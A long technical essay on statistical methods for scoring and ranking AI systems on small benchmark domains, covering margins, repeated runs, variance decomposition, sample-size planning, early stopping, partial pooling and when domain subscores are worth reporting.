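Large benchmarks have the opposite problem, since a test on enough items will detect differences that no user would notice. Neuhof and Benjamini handle this with an indifference margin. They test whether A is better than B by more than a margin δ, such as two percentage points. Counting all 570,000 MMLU combinations as units had given every model a single rank, but with that margin the ranges overlapped.

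The builder should set the margin in advance, based on how large a difference matters in practice. Choosing it after seeing the scores requires setting aside part of the data or of the error allowance, as with filtering. In small cells a margin adds little, because a test that can't show A is better at all can't show it is better by two points.

Two systems can be called equivalent only if the interval for the difference between them lies entirely within the margin. Overlapping ranges are not enough, even with a margin. Two systems that tie on two items are far from meeting this standard.

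### Leaderboards that people check repeatedly

All the guarantees so far assume that the number of items is fixed in advance and the ranges are computed once. But people often check the standings while an evaluation is still running, stop when the order seems clear, and add items when two systems are close. Each additional look increases the chance of a false claim.

Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Rank Confidence Sequences*, simulated six equally good models on 2,000 items and computed simultaneous ranges of ranks at 200 evenly spaced points. At least one range was wrong in 30% of runs with exact McNemar tests and Holm's correction, and in 51% with a normal approximation. The permitted rate was 5%. When they computed the ranges only once, at a planned point, the rates were 3.3% and 3.6%.

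An alternative method from September 2026 stays valid however often someone looks at the data. For each ordered pair of systems, A and B, it tracks the money of an imaginary gambler who starts with one unit. On each item, the gambler bets a fixed fraction λ of their current money that A will outscore B. If only A gets the item right, the money is multiplied by 1 + λ. If only B does, it is multiplied by 1 − λ. Otherwise it doesn't change. If A is no better than B, these bets are fair or unfavourable, and the chance that the money ever reaches 20 units is at most 5%. The method averages the results for five values of λ, from 0.03 to 0.5.

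The method covers all the systems at once by listing every possible ordering of them, including ties. It discards an ordering when the bets that should fail under it have grown to an average of 20 units, and it reports only what is true in every remaining ordering. Three systems have 13 possible orderings and eight have 545,835, so larger leaderboards need a shortcut. In the simulation with six equal models, the method produced a false statement in 1.6% of runs.

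The extra protection requires more evidence. With the default bets and items drawn from a wider population, separating two systems takes 13 discordant items that all favor the same system, compared with six for a single planned test. On larger benchmarks, the method can save work by dropping systems early. Khosravi and Huo used 6.2% of the full MMLU evaluation to determine whether each of 395 models belonged in the top three. But the list of systems must be fixed before the evaluation begins, so the guarantee doesn't cover a leaderboard that adds new models as they come out.

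## Repeating the same questions or writing more of them

When systems tie in a small domain, the easiest remedy is to run them again on the same items and average the results. With n items and R runs, a system has up to nR + 1 possible scores, so ten runs on two items allow 21 scores instead of three. This breaks many ties, but the new ranking still reflects only those two items. Although writing two more items takes more work and allows only five scores from a single run, it usually improves the estimate for the domain more than rerunning the original two.

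Repeating the same questions can't separate tied systems if their results don't change between runs. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models five times on each of 99 recent LeetCode programming problems. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on 79.7% of the problems. At that rate, a model's results on both items in a two-item cell would stay the same across all five runs about 64% of the time, and in those cases the cell would still score 0%, 50% or 100%.

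### Two sources of error

A cell score can differ from the system's true rate in the domain because the builder happened to pick easy or hard items, or because the system was lucky or unlucky on the run. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) separates these two sources of error. As before, pᵢ is the probability that the system gets item i right on any one run.

1. The average of R runs on item i varies around pᵢ with variance pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/R. The mean of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) over the domain is the *within-item variance*.
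2. Some items are harder than others, so pᵢ itself varies. Its variance over the domain is the *between-item variance*.
3. The result on a randomly chosen item therefore has a variance equal to the between-item variance plus the within-item variance divided by R. Averaging n independent items divides this by n.

Variance of the cell score = between-item variance / n + within-item variance / (nR)

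Adding items shrinks both terms, but adding runs shrinks only the second. For right-or-wrong items, the two variances add up to p(1 − p), where p is the true rate. Suppose a system has a true rate of 50%, a between-item variance of 0.20 and a within-item variance of 0.05.

| Items | Runs | Answers | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 35.4 points |
| 2 | 10 | 20 | 32.0 points |
| 2 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 31.6 points |
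| 4 | 1 | 4 | 25.0 points |
| 20 | 1 | 20 | 11.2 points |

Two new items reduce the error more than any number of runs on the old ones.

These variances are close to those Zhou and colleagues measured for several models, such as 0.19 and 0.05 for GPT-4.1. Even unlimited repetition would have narrowed the median model's interval by only 14%, and the most variable model's by 23%. Zhou and colleagues used a temperature of 0.3. Runs would probably differ more at a higher temperature, which makes a model pick its words more randomly.

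*ReasonBENCH* (2025) attributes only about 1% of the variance in its results to repeats, but that figure covers shifts that affect a whole run. Changes on single items between repeats would fall into the roughly one quarter of the variance that its analysis leaves unexplained.

Two runs of a benchmark are enough for a rough estimate of the within-item and between-item variance. The within-item variance is half the share of items on which the two runs disagree, so if they disagree on 10% of items, it is 0.05. Subtracting it from p(1 − p) gives the between-item variance. With more runs, the variance of the item averages still contains some run noise, so the builder has to subtract the within-item variance divided by the number of runs, R. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, shows that when comparing two models with five runs per question, variance estimates without this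 correction were off by around 70%, even with 2,000 questions. The estimates should come from the whole benchmark, since two items are far too few.

A common mistake is to count every repeat of a question as a new question. If a system always gets one tax question right and another wrong, ten runs give 10 correct answers out of 20. Wilson's formula with n = 20 gives an interval of 30% to 70%, although the last nine runs added no information about how well the system handles tax law. Counting each question once (n = 2) gives an interval of 9.5% to 90.5%.

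Zhou and colleagues found the same problem in their own data. Treating GPT-4.1's 495 answers to 99 problems as independent gave an interval 8.6 points wide. The correct width was 18.2 points for a claim about new problems and 4.1 points for a claim about those 99. For a small cell, a simple and usually cautious choice is to average the runs and use the number of items as n in Wilson's formula.

### When more runs are worth buying

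Repeated runs help most when the claim is only about the items tested, because the between-item term then disappears. In the example above, the standard error for benchmark accuracy on two items falls from 16 points with one run to 5 points with ten. Wang gives the example of a driving theory test whose questions are public. The same applies to a safety team that wants to know how often a system can break into one particular network.

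Repeated runs also help when a system's answers vary a lot. Miller works through a case in which the items' success probabilities are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, so the between-item variance is 1/12 and the within-item variance is 1/6. With two items, ten runs of each reduce the standard error from 35 percentage points to 22, which is lower than the 25 points from running four items once. The first few runs help most. Two runs cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds.

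Setting the temperature to zero makes answers more repeatable but doesn't make the score more reliable. In Miller's example with true-or-false questions, a model at temperature zero always gives its more likely answer, so it always gets an item right if its probability of a correct answer was above 50%, and otherwise always gets it wrong. This triples the between-item variance from 1/12 to 1/4, and more runs can't reduce it. If a model picks a multiple-choice option without reasoning first, scoring the probability it gives to the correct option is a better way to remove run noise.

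The case for more runs is stronger when comparing two systems. The same questions tend to be hard for both, so much of the between-question variance cancels out in the difference between their scores, while the run noise of both systems remains. Wang compared many pairs of models and found that run noise usually made up most of the remaining variance. On HumanEval, a set of 164 coding questions, two typical models need to differ by 11 points for a significant result without pairing their scores by question. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and pairing combined with averaging over many runs reduces it to 2 to 4.

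How far this holds depends on the temperature. On CRUXEval, another coding benchmark, Wang found that run noise was larger than item noise at a temperature of 0.8 but smaller at 0.2. At 0.3, Zhou and colleagues still could not separate 12 of 15 neighbouring pairs of models after five runs on all 99 problems. Nobody can tell which kind of noise is larger in a two-item cell, because two items are too few to estimate how much the gap between two systems varies from item to item.

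Adding questions or repeating them does not reduce some errors. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) finds that when a language model grades the answers and favours certain systems, only adding more judges reduces that error. Prompt wording is another source of error. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) looked for the best use of a testing budget on 200 questions from MMLU. Questions accounted for about 80% of the variance, so the best plan was to use all of them before adding new wordings of the prompt.

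### How repetition changed the AI4Math rankings

*Do Repetitions Matter?* (Alvarado Gonzalez, Bruno Hernandez and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on AI4Math, a benchmark of 105 mathematics problems in seven domains of 14 to 16 items. The researchers ran each model three times in each of four settings (English or Spanish, with or without an instruction to reason step by step). They compared the 12 resulting single-run rankings with rankings based on the majority result of the three runs.

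Ten of the 12 single-run rankings reversed the order of at least one pair of models. Using two runs removed about 83% of these inversions. Increasing the number of runs from one to three reduced the standard error by only about 5%, from 0.0288 to 0.0273.

The ranking results are less dramatic than they look. Eight models form 28 pairs, and one near tie is enough for a ranking to count as inverted. The three-run ranking also includes the runs it is compared with, and any two runs supply two thirds of its data, so some of the agreement comes from this overlap. When the researchers went from one run to three, none of the seven comparisons with Grok-4, the top model, changed between significant and not significant. These rankings all used the full set of 105 problems, and rankings within a domain of 15 would probably be less stable.

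The 5% figure is harder to interpret. Alvarado Gonzalez and colleagues calculated the standard error from the spread between runs and describe it as falling roughly in proportion to 1/√R, but three runs would then reduce it by 42%. The variance formula better shows how much repetition helps with new problems. On average, lasting differences between items accounted for 68% of the variance in their results (this share is the intraclass correlation). At that share, three runs reduce the standard error by about 11%.

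Repeating the same questions can settle which system ranks higher on them but not which is better across the domain, because repetition averages out only the random variation between runs. Suppose system A has a 90% chance of answering the first of two items correctly and a 30% chance on the second, while system B has 60% and 40%. A's expected accuracy on the benchmark is 60% and B's is 50%. After one run, A leads 36% of the time, B leads 21% of the time, and otherwise they tie. After 100 runs, A leads about 99% of the time. A's 10-point lead is the average of a 30-point lead on one item and a 10-point deficit on the other. A third item could resemble either one, and the 100 runs don't show which kind is more common in the domain.

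### How many items a domain needs

For a 95% margin of error of ±m around a score, the usual planning formula is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

The margin of error is widest at a true rate of 50%, where a margin of ±10 points requires about 96 items and ±5 points requires about 384.

For comparing two systems, Miller gives a formula that includes the number of runs:

n = 7.85 × (between-item variance of the difference + within-item variance of A / R + within-item variance of B / R) / δ²

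With one run and right-or-wrong items, the sum in brackets equals d − δ², where d is the share of discordant items and δ is the gap to detect. This gives the formula from the previous section. If a fifth of the items are discordant, detecting a 10-point gap takes 7.85 × (0.20 − 0.01) / 0.01 ≈ 150 items.

These numbers apply to each domain that gets its own score.

| Goal | Items per domain | Items for 12 domains |
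|---|---|---|
| Margin of 10 points | 96 | 1,152 |
| Margin of 5 points | 384 | 4,608 |
| 80% chance of detecting a 10-point gap | 150 | 1,800 |

A builder with no earlier results has to guess d. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a summary of Miller's paper, reports that frontier models' scores on the same questions usually have a correlation between 0.3 and 0.7. For systems with true rates near 50%, a correlation of 0.7 means that about 16% of items are discordant and that detecting a 10-point gap takes about 120 items. With a correlation of 0.3, about 36% are discordant and detecting the same gap takes about 270 items.

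Solving the formula for δ gives the smallest gap that a cell of a given size can detect. With eight items, a fifth of them discordant, that gap is 31 points. Two systems that disagree on a fifth of the items can't differ by more than 20 points, so no possible gap between them is detectable.

Miller suggests that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000 questions, based on an example in which detecting a 3-point gap takes 969. But the example miscalculates the variance of the difference between two systems' item scores as 1/9. It should be 1/12, because each system's scores have a variance of 1/12 and the correlation between them is 0.5. The corrected answer is about 730 questions, still far more than most domains have.

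These formulas are for planning, and results from small cells still need Wilson intervals and exact tests. Miller recommends intervals based on the central limit theorem, but Bowyer and colleagues later found that these are too narrow in small samples. They found the same problem with intervals for the difference between two models tested on the same questions, where only Bayesian intervals kept roughly the right coverage when there were few questions.

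### Items that come in groups

The item counts above assume independent items. For grouped items, Miller recommends the clustered standard errors mentioned earlier, which add a term for every pair of items in the same group:

SE²(clustered) = SE² + (2/n²) × sum of (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄) over all such pairs

Here sᵢ is the score on item i and s̄ is the mean score. If a system tends to get whole groups of items right or wrong, most of these products are positive and the standard error grows. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one, so the questions gave only as much precision as about 1,000 independent ones (9,622 / 3.05²). On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, the ratio was 1.88.

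A benchmark with grouped items needs 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many items as one with independent items, where m is the number of items in a group and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group. The healthcare domain of DEEPWEB-BENCH has nine tasks with 64 answers each. If ρ were only 0.1, the multiplier would be 7.3, and the 576 answers would be equivalent to about 79 independent ones. Reaching the equivalent of 96 would take 11 tasks. Adding more answers to the existing nine tasks could never raise the total above 90.

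### Stopping when the score is precise enough

Many evaluations repeat every item the same number of times, even after the results are clear. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) presents optstop, a tool from the UK AI Security Institute for ending tests early. As answers come in, it recalculates Bayesian intervals for single items and for groups of items, such as one model's results on one task. It stops repeating an item, or testing a whole group, once the corresponding interval is narrow enough.

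Pilditch tried this in nine settings with about 200 items and ten runs each, and required the group's 97% interval to be narrower than 5 points. Every test ran to the end, while the tool recorded where it would have stopped. Stopping there would have skipped 57% to 97% of the planned answers and changed the scores by 0.6 points on average. For right-or-wrong items, it would have skipped 59% to 84% of the answers.

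The savings depend on how much repetition the original plan contained. In one setting the tool stopped after 318 answers on 200 items, fewer than two per item, so it mostly skipped repeats. With 100 items and five runs on each of three tasks, it saved 59.5%, compared with an average of 81.1% in the main experiment. Splitting results into finer groups also takes more data in total, because each group must reach the required precision separately. If a system's estimated success rate is below 1%, the tool stops only when the interval is much narrower, because a rare success might still occur.

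optstop estimates the average success rate over the items in the group, so a narrow interval applies mainly to those items. In simulations that checked its 94% intervals against the success rate in a wider population, the intervals contained that rate only about 80% of the time. Pilditch attributes the gap partly to the intervals estimating the rate for the tested items rather than for the population, and the variance formula supports that. The choice of items and the run noise contributed equally to the error in those simulations, so a 94% interval that allowed only for run noise would contain the population rate about 82% of the time.

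When a cell has no more items, the tool can only add runs or stop. More runs on two tax questions can produce a narrow interval for those two questions but can't make the score for tax law precise. The tool also has a fallback rule that stops a test when the interval is no longer shrinking noticeably, however wide it is. Anyone using it on small domains should therefore check which rule ended the test.

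### Spending a fixed budget

Suppose a builder is limited to 100 items and wants to cover 12 domains. The table shows the Wilson margin for a score near 50% under four designs.

| Design | Items behind each score | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Separate scores for 12 domains | 8 or 9 | ±28 points |
| 12 domains merged into 4 groups | 25 | ±18 points |
| 4 domains, the other 8 dropped | 25 | ±18 points |
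| One overall score | 100 | ±10 points |

Dividing the questions equally among the 12 domains is the best way to steady a macro-average. In the earlier example with 90 law, 8 chemistry and 2 music questions, the macro-average had a standard deviation of 13.3 points. Dividing the same 100 questions equally among the three subjects would reduce it to 5.0 points. But an equal split doesn't give any of the 12 domains enough questions for a useful score of its own.

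Merging domains and dropping domains can give the same margin of error, but they support different claims. A merged score covers more subjects but can hide large differences between them. In AI4Math, the models' estimated accuracy was about 89% in algebra and 29% in geometry, so a merged score near 59% would misrepresent both. Merging works best for subjects that a user would treat as one, such as income tax and corporate tax. The builder should choose the groups before seeing any scores. Dropping domains is better when readers need to decide about one subject.

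Part of the budget could also go to runs. Zhou and colleagues derive the number of runs that gives the smallest error for a given budget:

R = √[(within-item variance × cost of a new item) / (between-item variance × cost of one run on an item)]

With the variances from the first example, if writing an item costs 100 times as much as a run, the best number of runs per item is five. At $100 per item and $1 per run, a budget of $2,100 covers 20 items with five runs each, and the standard error is 10.2 points. Running the same 20 items once each costs $2,020 and gives a standard error of 11.2 points, and the remaining $80 is too little for another item. The cost of a run should include all the systems in the test. With ten systems at $1 each, a run costs $10 per item, and the best number of runs falls to between one and two.

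None of these designs is large enough to compare systems closely within a domain. Detecting a 10-point gap in a single domain takes about 150 items, more than the builder has across all 12 domains.

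## Using other domains to steady a small cell

A benchmark builder who can't add more items to a small domain can use results from the other domains. If a domain has two items out of 100, a system's answers to the other 98 give some information about how well it would do in that domain, because systems that are good at most subjects tend to be good at the rest. Pooling methods use this information to different degrees.

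*No pooling* estimates each domain from its own items only, as all the intervals and tests so far have done. *Full pooling* gives every domain the system's overall score. *Partial pooling* takes a weighted average of the two, and the more items a domain has, the more weight its own score gets.

### Adding imaginary items

The simplest form of partial pooling is the beta-binomial model. It works like the Bayesian interval with a uniform prior, except that the prior has its mean at the system's overall score. Suppose a system is right 40% of the time overall and the prior is worth ten items. The estimate is then the same as if the system had also answered ten imaginary items in the domain and got four of them right:

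estimate = (k + 10 × 0.40) / (n + 10)

With two real items, scores of 0, 1 and 2 correct become estimates of 33%, 42% and 50%. The 95% interval for 0 of 2 runs from 11% to 61%, compared with 1% to 71% under the uniform prior.

The choice of ten items is an assumption about how much the system's true rate varies between domains. A prior with mean μ and a weight of m items implies a standard deviation of √(μ(1 − μ)/(m + 1)), which is about 15 points here. Other assumptions give very different estimates from the same two answers.

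| Spread of true rates between domains | Prior is worth | 0 of 2 becomes | 2 of 2 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 points | 2.8 items | 23% | 65% |
| 15 points | 10 items | 33% | 50% |
| 5 points | 95 items | 39% | 41% |

If the true rates really do vary by 15 points, we can calculate the typical (root-mean-square) error of each approach.

| Items in the domain | No pooling | Full pooling | Partial pooling |
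|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33.0 points | 14.8 points | 13.5 points |
| 20 | 10.4 points | 14.8 points | 8.5 points |
| 100 | 4.7 points | 14.8 points | 4.5 points |

Partial pooling has the smallest error in every row. With two tax questions, though, ignoring the domain's own score and reporting the overall score would be almost as accurate.

### How pooling breaks a tie

Suppose two systems both score 0 of 2 in tax law, but one has an overall rate of 60% and the other 20%. With a prior worth ten items, centred on each system's overall rate, their tax law estimates become 6/12 = 50% and 2/12 = 17%. This difference comes from their results in other domains and the assumption that those results carry over to tax law.

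The assumption can also outweigh the domain's own results. If the weaker system had answered both tax questions correctly, its estimate would be 4/12 = 33%, still below the 50% of a system that got both wrong. That order may well be the better prediction, but a table that ranks systems on tax law by these estimates will mostly repeat the overall ranking.

One response is to use a set of priors and report the range of results, as *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) does. With priors worth from 2 to 50 items, the estimates for the two tied systems range from 30% to 58% and from 10% to 19%. The first system ranks higher under every prior because they all assume that overall performance carries over to the domain.

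### Estimating the amount of pooling

A mixed-effects logistic model estimates the spread between domains from the results of all the systems together. It adds up terms on the log-odds scale, where p is the probability that a given system gets a given item right:

log(p / (1 − p)) = average + system + domain + item + system-by-domain

The system term is higher for better systems, and the domain and item terms are lower for harder material. Only the system-by-domain term allows a system to be unusually good or bad at one subject. For example, a system with a 40% chance on typical items has log-odds of −0.41. In a domain whose term is −1, its chance falls to 20%. Adding a system-by-domain term of +0.5 raises that to 29%.

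The model treats the item and system-by-domain terms as random draws from zero-mean normal distributions and estimates each distribution's standard deviation. The standard deviation of the system-by-domain terms determines the amount of pooling. If it is zero, systems have the same order in every domain, although some domains can still be harder. If it is large, each cell's estimate depends mainly on its own items. With a standard deviation of 0.5 and scores near 50%, a cell's own departure from the expected score gets a weight of roughly 11% if the cell has two items and 76% if it has 50.

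Small cells make that standard deviation hard to estimate. Suppose one system answers two items in each of 12 domains. If its true rate were 40% in every domain, its domain scores would have a standard deviation of 35 points by chance alone. If its true rates had a standard deviation of 15 points, that of its scores would be only slightly higher, at 36. Someone estimating the spread in true rates from these 12 scores would get zero between a third and a half of the time, depending on the estimator, and would then pool fully. Adding more systems helps, but less than it would if they didn't all answer the same items.

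*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) recommends Bayesian or nonparametric methods when data are sparse, and mixed models with point estimates only when coverage is dense. It warns against fitting an ordinary linear model to pass/fail results, which overstates the residual noise and understates how much tasks and systems matter. If several methods identify different sources of variation as the largest, the paper concludes that the benchmark has too little data to determine which one is.

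A builder can also test whether pooling improves predictions. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a trial in which participants attempted five laboratory tasks with help from either a language model or the internet. The researchers fitted one statistical model that treated the tasks separately and another that partially pooled them, then chose the second because it performed better in cross-validation.

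### HiBayES and sparse data

In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) describe a package the UK AI Security Institute released for fitting Bayesian versions of these models. They designed it partly for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points, such as expensive agent tests. They argue that t-tests become unreliable below about 20 to 30 points per group, while partial pooling keeps the estimates stable.

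Their first example has far more data than that. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions, and the Bayesian model estimated its accuracy at 47% (44% to 49%) on coding and 84% (83% to 85%) on reasoning. The overall estimate falls midway between the two, while the share of all questions answered correctly is about 78%. This is the same choice between a macro-average and a micro-average described earlier, and using a Bayesian model doesn't settle which one a reader needs.

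In the second example, which compares Claude with GPT-4o on four benchmarks, pooling changes very little because even the smallest benchmark has 257 items. The hierarchical model puts GPT-4o ahead on the same two benchmarks as ordinary t-tests do. Its 95% intervals are wider than the conventional error bars, which Luettgau and colleagues consider overconfident, but those bars show only one standard error. An ordinary 95% interval for the coding score runs from 44% to 50%, almost the same as the model's.

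The priors in these examples would matter much more in a small cell, because two items can't override them as thousands can. The priors give the spread between domains a typical size of 0.1 on the log-odds scale, or about 2.5 points near a score of 50%. If the spread were exactly 0.1, a system with an overall rate of 40% that failed both items in a domain would get an estimate of 39.8% for that domain. Anyone who copies these settings for a table of small domains will therefore get nearly full pooling.

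HiBayES also treats two systems as equivalent when one system's interval lies entirely inside the other's. This happens easily in small cells. Under a uniform prior, the interval for 0 of 2 (1% to 71%) contains the whole interval for 40 of 100 (31% to 50%), but that is little evidence that the two systems are equally good. The earlier standard is safer because it requires the interval for the difference to lie within a margin chosen in advance.

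Luettgau and colleagues also prepared a second dataset for the low-data case, drawn from the agent benchmark GAIA, with ten repeats per task for each configuration. These repeats provide more information about the tested tasks than about new ones.

*Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) gives better evidence that pooling helps with sparse data, though it pools across tasks instead of domains. It fits a beta distribution, or a mixture of several, to the success rates of all the tasks in a group, then uses five runs per task to predict measures of repeated success over 60 runs. On three datasets, the average error was 1.4 to 6.6 points, compared with 13 to 15 points for naive estimates. Pooling removed much of the noise between runs but didn't add any problems. The intervals also account for the limited number of problems, so for models on 30 problems from AIME 2025 they were still 25 to 30 points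 wide.

### What NIST's comparison found

Keller and colleagues compared three ways of estimating accuracy, using simulated data and the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks. The first was a simple average with the usual standard error. The second, which they call regression-free, also averages the question scores but uses repeated trials and a standard error suited to the quantity being estimated. The third was a mixed-effects logistic model.

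On GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, all three methods gave similar estimates of generalized accuracy. The simple average had the widest intervals and the mixed model the narrowest. NIST describes the simple average as valid for this purpose, so the mixed model's advantage is its precision.

That advantage depends on the model being well specified. A mixed model assumes more about the data than an average does, for example that item difficulties are normally distributed. If half a domain's items are trivial and the other half nearly impossible, that assumption is wrong and the narrower interval may not be justified. NIST notes that the model also offers some ways to check its assumptions, but a domain with two items provides almost no data for those checks. The GPQA-Diamond comparison covers a whole benchmark, so it doesn't show how the three methods would rank in a cell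 that small.

The fitted item terms are useful even if you never publish a pooled score. In GPQA-Diamond, chemistry questions were particularly hard for the 22 models. A low chemistry score may therefore reflect the questions more than the system. The question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to the estimated difficulties, so pooling items by those labels would not group items of similar difficulty.

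### When a domain score beats the total

Pooling helps most when domains measure nearly the same thing, but then there is less reason to report them separately. For educational tests, Haberman (2008), in *When Can Subscores Have Value?*, proposed that a subscore (the score on one part of a test) is worth reporting only if it estimates the test-taker's true score on that part more accurately than the total score does. For a benchmark, that true score is the system's generalized accuracy in the domain.

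The subscore adds value if its *reliability* is greater than the proportion by which the total score reduces the squared error in estimating the true subscore. Reliability is the correlation between scores on two equivalent sets of items. Both numbers are between 0 and 1.

*An NCME Instructional Module on Subscores* (Sinharay, Puhan and Haberman, 2011) applies this to a test for primary school teachers with 30 questions in each of four subjects.

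| Subject | Reliability of the subscore | Error reduction from the total |
|---|---|---|
| Language arts | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Mathematics | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Social studies | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Science | 0.72 | 0.79 |

Even with 30 questions per subject, only mathematics passes. For the other three subjects, the total score is a better guide to a candidate's ability in the subject than the subject score.

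An analysis of shorter tests split the mathematics and science questions into three matched forms, each with ten questions per subject. Of the 6,035 candidates who scored in the bottom quarter in science on the first form, 34% scored above that cutoff on the second and 49% on the third. Science scores on the first form had a correlation of 0.42 with science scores on the second, but 0.50 with the total for mathematics and science. Many AI benchmarks have fewer than ten questions in their smaller domains.

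In all four subjects, combining the subscore with the total gave better estimates than either alone. One hypothetical candidate scored 12 in mathematics, where the average was 19.4, but had a total close to average. Her estimated true score in mathematics was 13.1 from the subscore alone, 18.3 from the total alone and 14.4 from both. This is partial pooling, with weights calculated from thousands of candidates. The combined estimate stays close to the subscore because the mathematics score was fairly reliable.

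Reliable subscores are uncommon. In *When Can Subscores Be Expected To Have Added Value?*, Sinharay (2010) examined 25 real tests and found that 16 had no subscore that passed. His simulations suggest that, to pass, a subscore needs roughly 20 items and a correlation below about 0.85 with the other subscores, after correcting for measurement error. In *Added Value of Subscores and Hypothesis Testing*, Sinharay (2019) added significance tests because the two numbers being compared are estimates.

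Benton (2012), in *Calculating the number of marks needed in a subtest*, derived the reliability that a subscore needs. If a test has k parts of equal length and the true abilities in any two parts have a correlation of ρ, the subscore beats the total when

reliability > ((k − 1)ρ² + 2ρ − 1) / (kρ)

For school examinations in biology, chemistry and physics, where ρ was about 0.9, each subject needed 60 marks. The minimum was about 30 marks for a 180-mark test with ρ at 0.8, which Benton considered a generous assumption.

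Applying the formula to a benchmark with 12 domains, and assuming that its items are as informative as those exam marks (60 of them give a reliability of 0.9), gives these minimums:

| Correlation between true abilities | Reliability needed | Items per domain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.46 | 6 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 26 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 60 |

In every row, a two-item domain is below the minimum needed to beat the total. A domain score that beats the total can still have a very wide interval.

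Feinberg and Wainer (2014), in *A Simple Equation to Predict a Subscore's Value*, offer a shortcut, which they fitted to simulations:

value = 1.15 + 0.51 × reliability − 0.67 × correlation with the rest of the test

The correlation is again corrected for measurement error, and a subscore is worth reporting if the result is above 1. On a training examination for doctors, the result was 1.3 for a subscore with a reliability of 0.86 and a correlation of 0.41, and 0.9 for one with a reliability of 0.59 and a correlation of 0.82.

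None of these thresholds transfers exactly to AI. Reliability and correlation depend on how much the test-takers differ, and ten systems are too few to estimate either well. Epoch AI finds a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of AI benchmarks, but cautions that models released years apart will rank similarly on almost any benchmark. A correlation that comes mostly from comparing old models with new ones is weak evidence that the total can predict differences between this year's leading models, which are the differences buyers usually want to know about.

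### Are the domains of Humanity's Last Exam distinct?

Humanity's Last Exam is a benchmark of 2,500 expert-level questions in eight subject categories. Sharma, Nadela and Matteson (2026), in *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, tested whether the categories correspond to distinct abilities. They used 29 models' answers to 428 multiple-choice questions without images, after removing 85 that every model got wrong.

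In their main test, they described each question by the list of models that answered it correctly. If physics were a separate ability, physics questions would tend to have similar lists, because models good at physics would solve them and others wouldn't. They summarised the lists with three principal components, the directions in which the lists vary most. The subject labels explained 3.5% of the variance in these components.

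That number needs a baseline, because labels explain some variance by chance. The researchers simulated 29 models with a single general ability and no subject strengths. The labels explained 3.1% of the variance on average in these simulations, and only a figure above 4.2% would have counted as evidence of distinct subjects. In a second test, which removed the effect of general ability, questions within a subject had no more similar results than questions from different subjects.

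This result makes clearly separate abilities for different subjects unlikely, but the researchers say that small subject-specific differences remain possible. In simulations with two or three groups of subjects, the main test detected the difference 79% of the time when the groups' abilities had a correlation of 0.8, but only about a third of the time when the correlation was 0.9.

One of the four tests found a difference. Across pairs of subjects, the median correlation between the two rankings of the models was 0.43. In simulations with a single ability, the median averaged 0.68 and was as low as 0.43 only 0.6% of the time. This result would survive a Bonferroni correction for four tests, so it is hard to dismiss. But the main test found no difference, and it would almost always have detected abilities different enough to produce a correlation of 0.43. Differences between models that cut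 across the subject labels, which the simulations didn't include, might explain this.

The baseline of 0.68 means that rankings would change noticeably from subject to subject even if the models differed only in general ability, because some subjects had few usable questions (22 in chemistry and 18 in engineering). So a leaderboard with a different order in each column is not, by itself, evidence that the models have different strengths.

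The study covers about a fifth of the benchmark, and the 29 models are not a random sample. A much larger study of MMLU, *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026), reached a more mixed conclusion. It used partial pooling to estimate the abilities of 4,272 models in 56 subjects, and chose the amount of pooling by cross-validation. In most subjects the ranking was almost the same as the general one, but in college mathematics the correlation between the two was only 0.44. Switching to full pooling lowered 271 models by more than 1,000 places in the overall ranking, because many had done well on items that didn't fit a single common order.

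In simulations of 100 systems and 18 domains, no pooling estimated abilities in a domain much worse than partial pooling did, at every simulated level of difference between domains. Full pooling did as well as partial pooling when domains were similar and clearly worse when they weren't. However, the smallest simulated domain had 50 items, and the smallest MMLU subject has 91. About 98% of the real models were community variants of a few original models, so the number of models overstates how varied the evidence is.

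### Why AI4Math doesn't settle the question

Alvarado Gonzalez and colleagues had to choose between models with and without system-by-domain terms for AI4Math, their benchmark of 105 problems in seven domains. They compared the two using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which rewards fit and penalises extra terms:

BIC = −2 × log-likelihood + number of terms × ln(number of observations)

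The model without system-by-domain terms scored 163.3 lower than the model with them, and lower is better. The paper concludes that the systems' relative order is stable across domains.

That conclusion is less secure than the gap makes it seem, because the penalty is large. Eight systems and seven domains require (8 − 1) × (7 − 1) = 42 extra terms. Three runs in each of four settings give 105 × 3 × 4 × 8 = 10,080 answers, so the penalty is 42 × ln(10,080) ≈ 387. Since BIC rose by only 163, the extra terms improved the fit by about 224. If the order of the systems were the same in every domain and the answers were independent, chance would improve the fit by only about 42.

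The choice of model also depends on what counts as an observation. If the 105 problems are the observations, the penalty is 42 × ln(105) ≈ 195, and the model with system-by-domain terms has the lower BIC by about 28.

This doesn't establish that the systems have different strengths by domain, because the 10,080 answers aren't independent. Each system answered each problem 12 times. The fitted models have random terms for the problem and for the problem within a run, but none for a system's consistent difficulty with a particular problem. If a system always misses one geometry problem, the models treat its 12 wrong answers as 12 separate pieces of evidence that it is bad at geometry.

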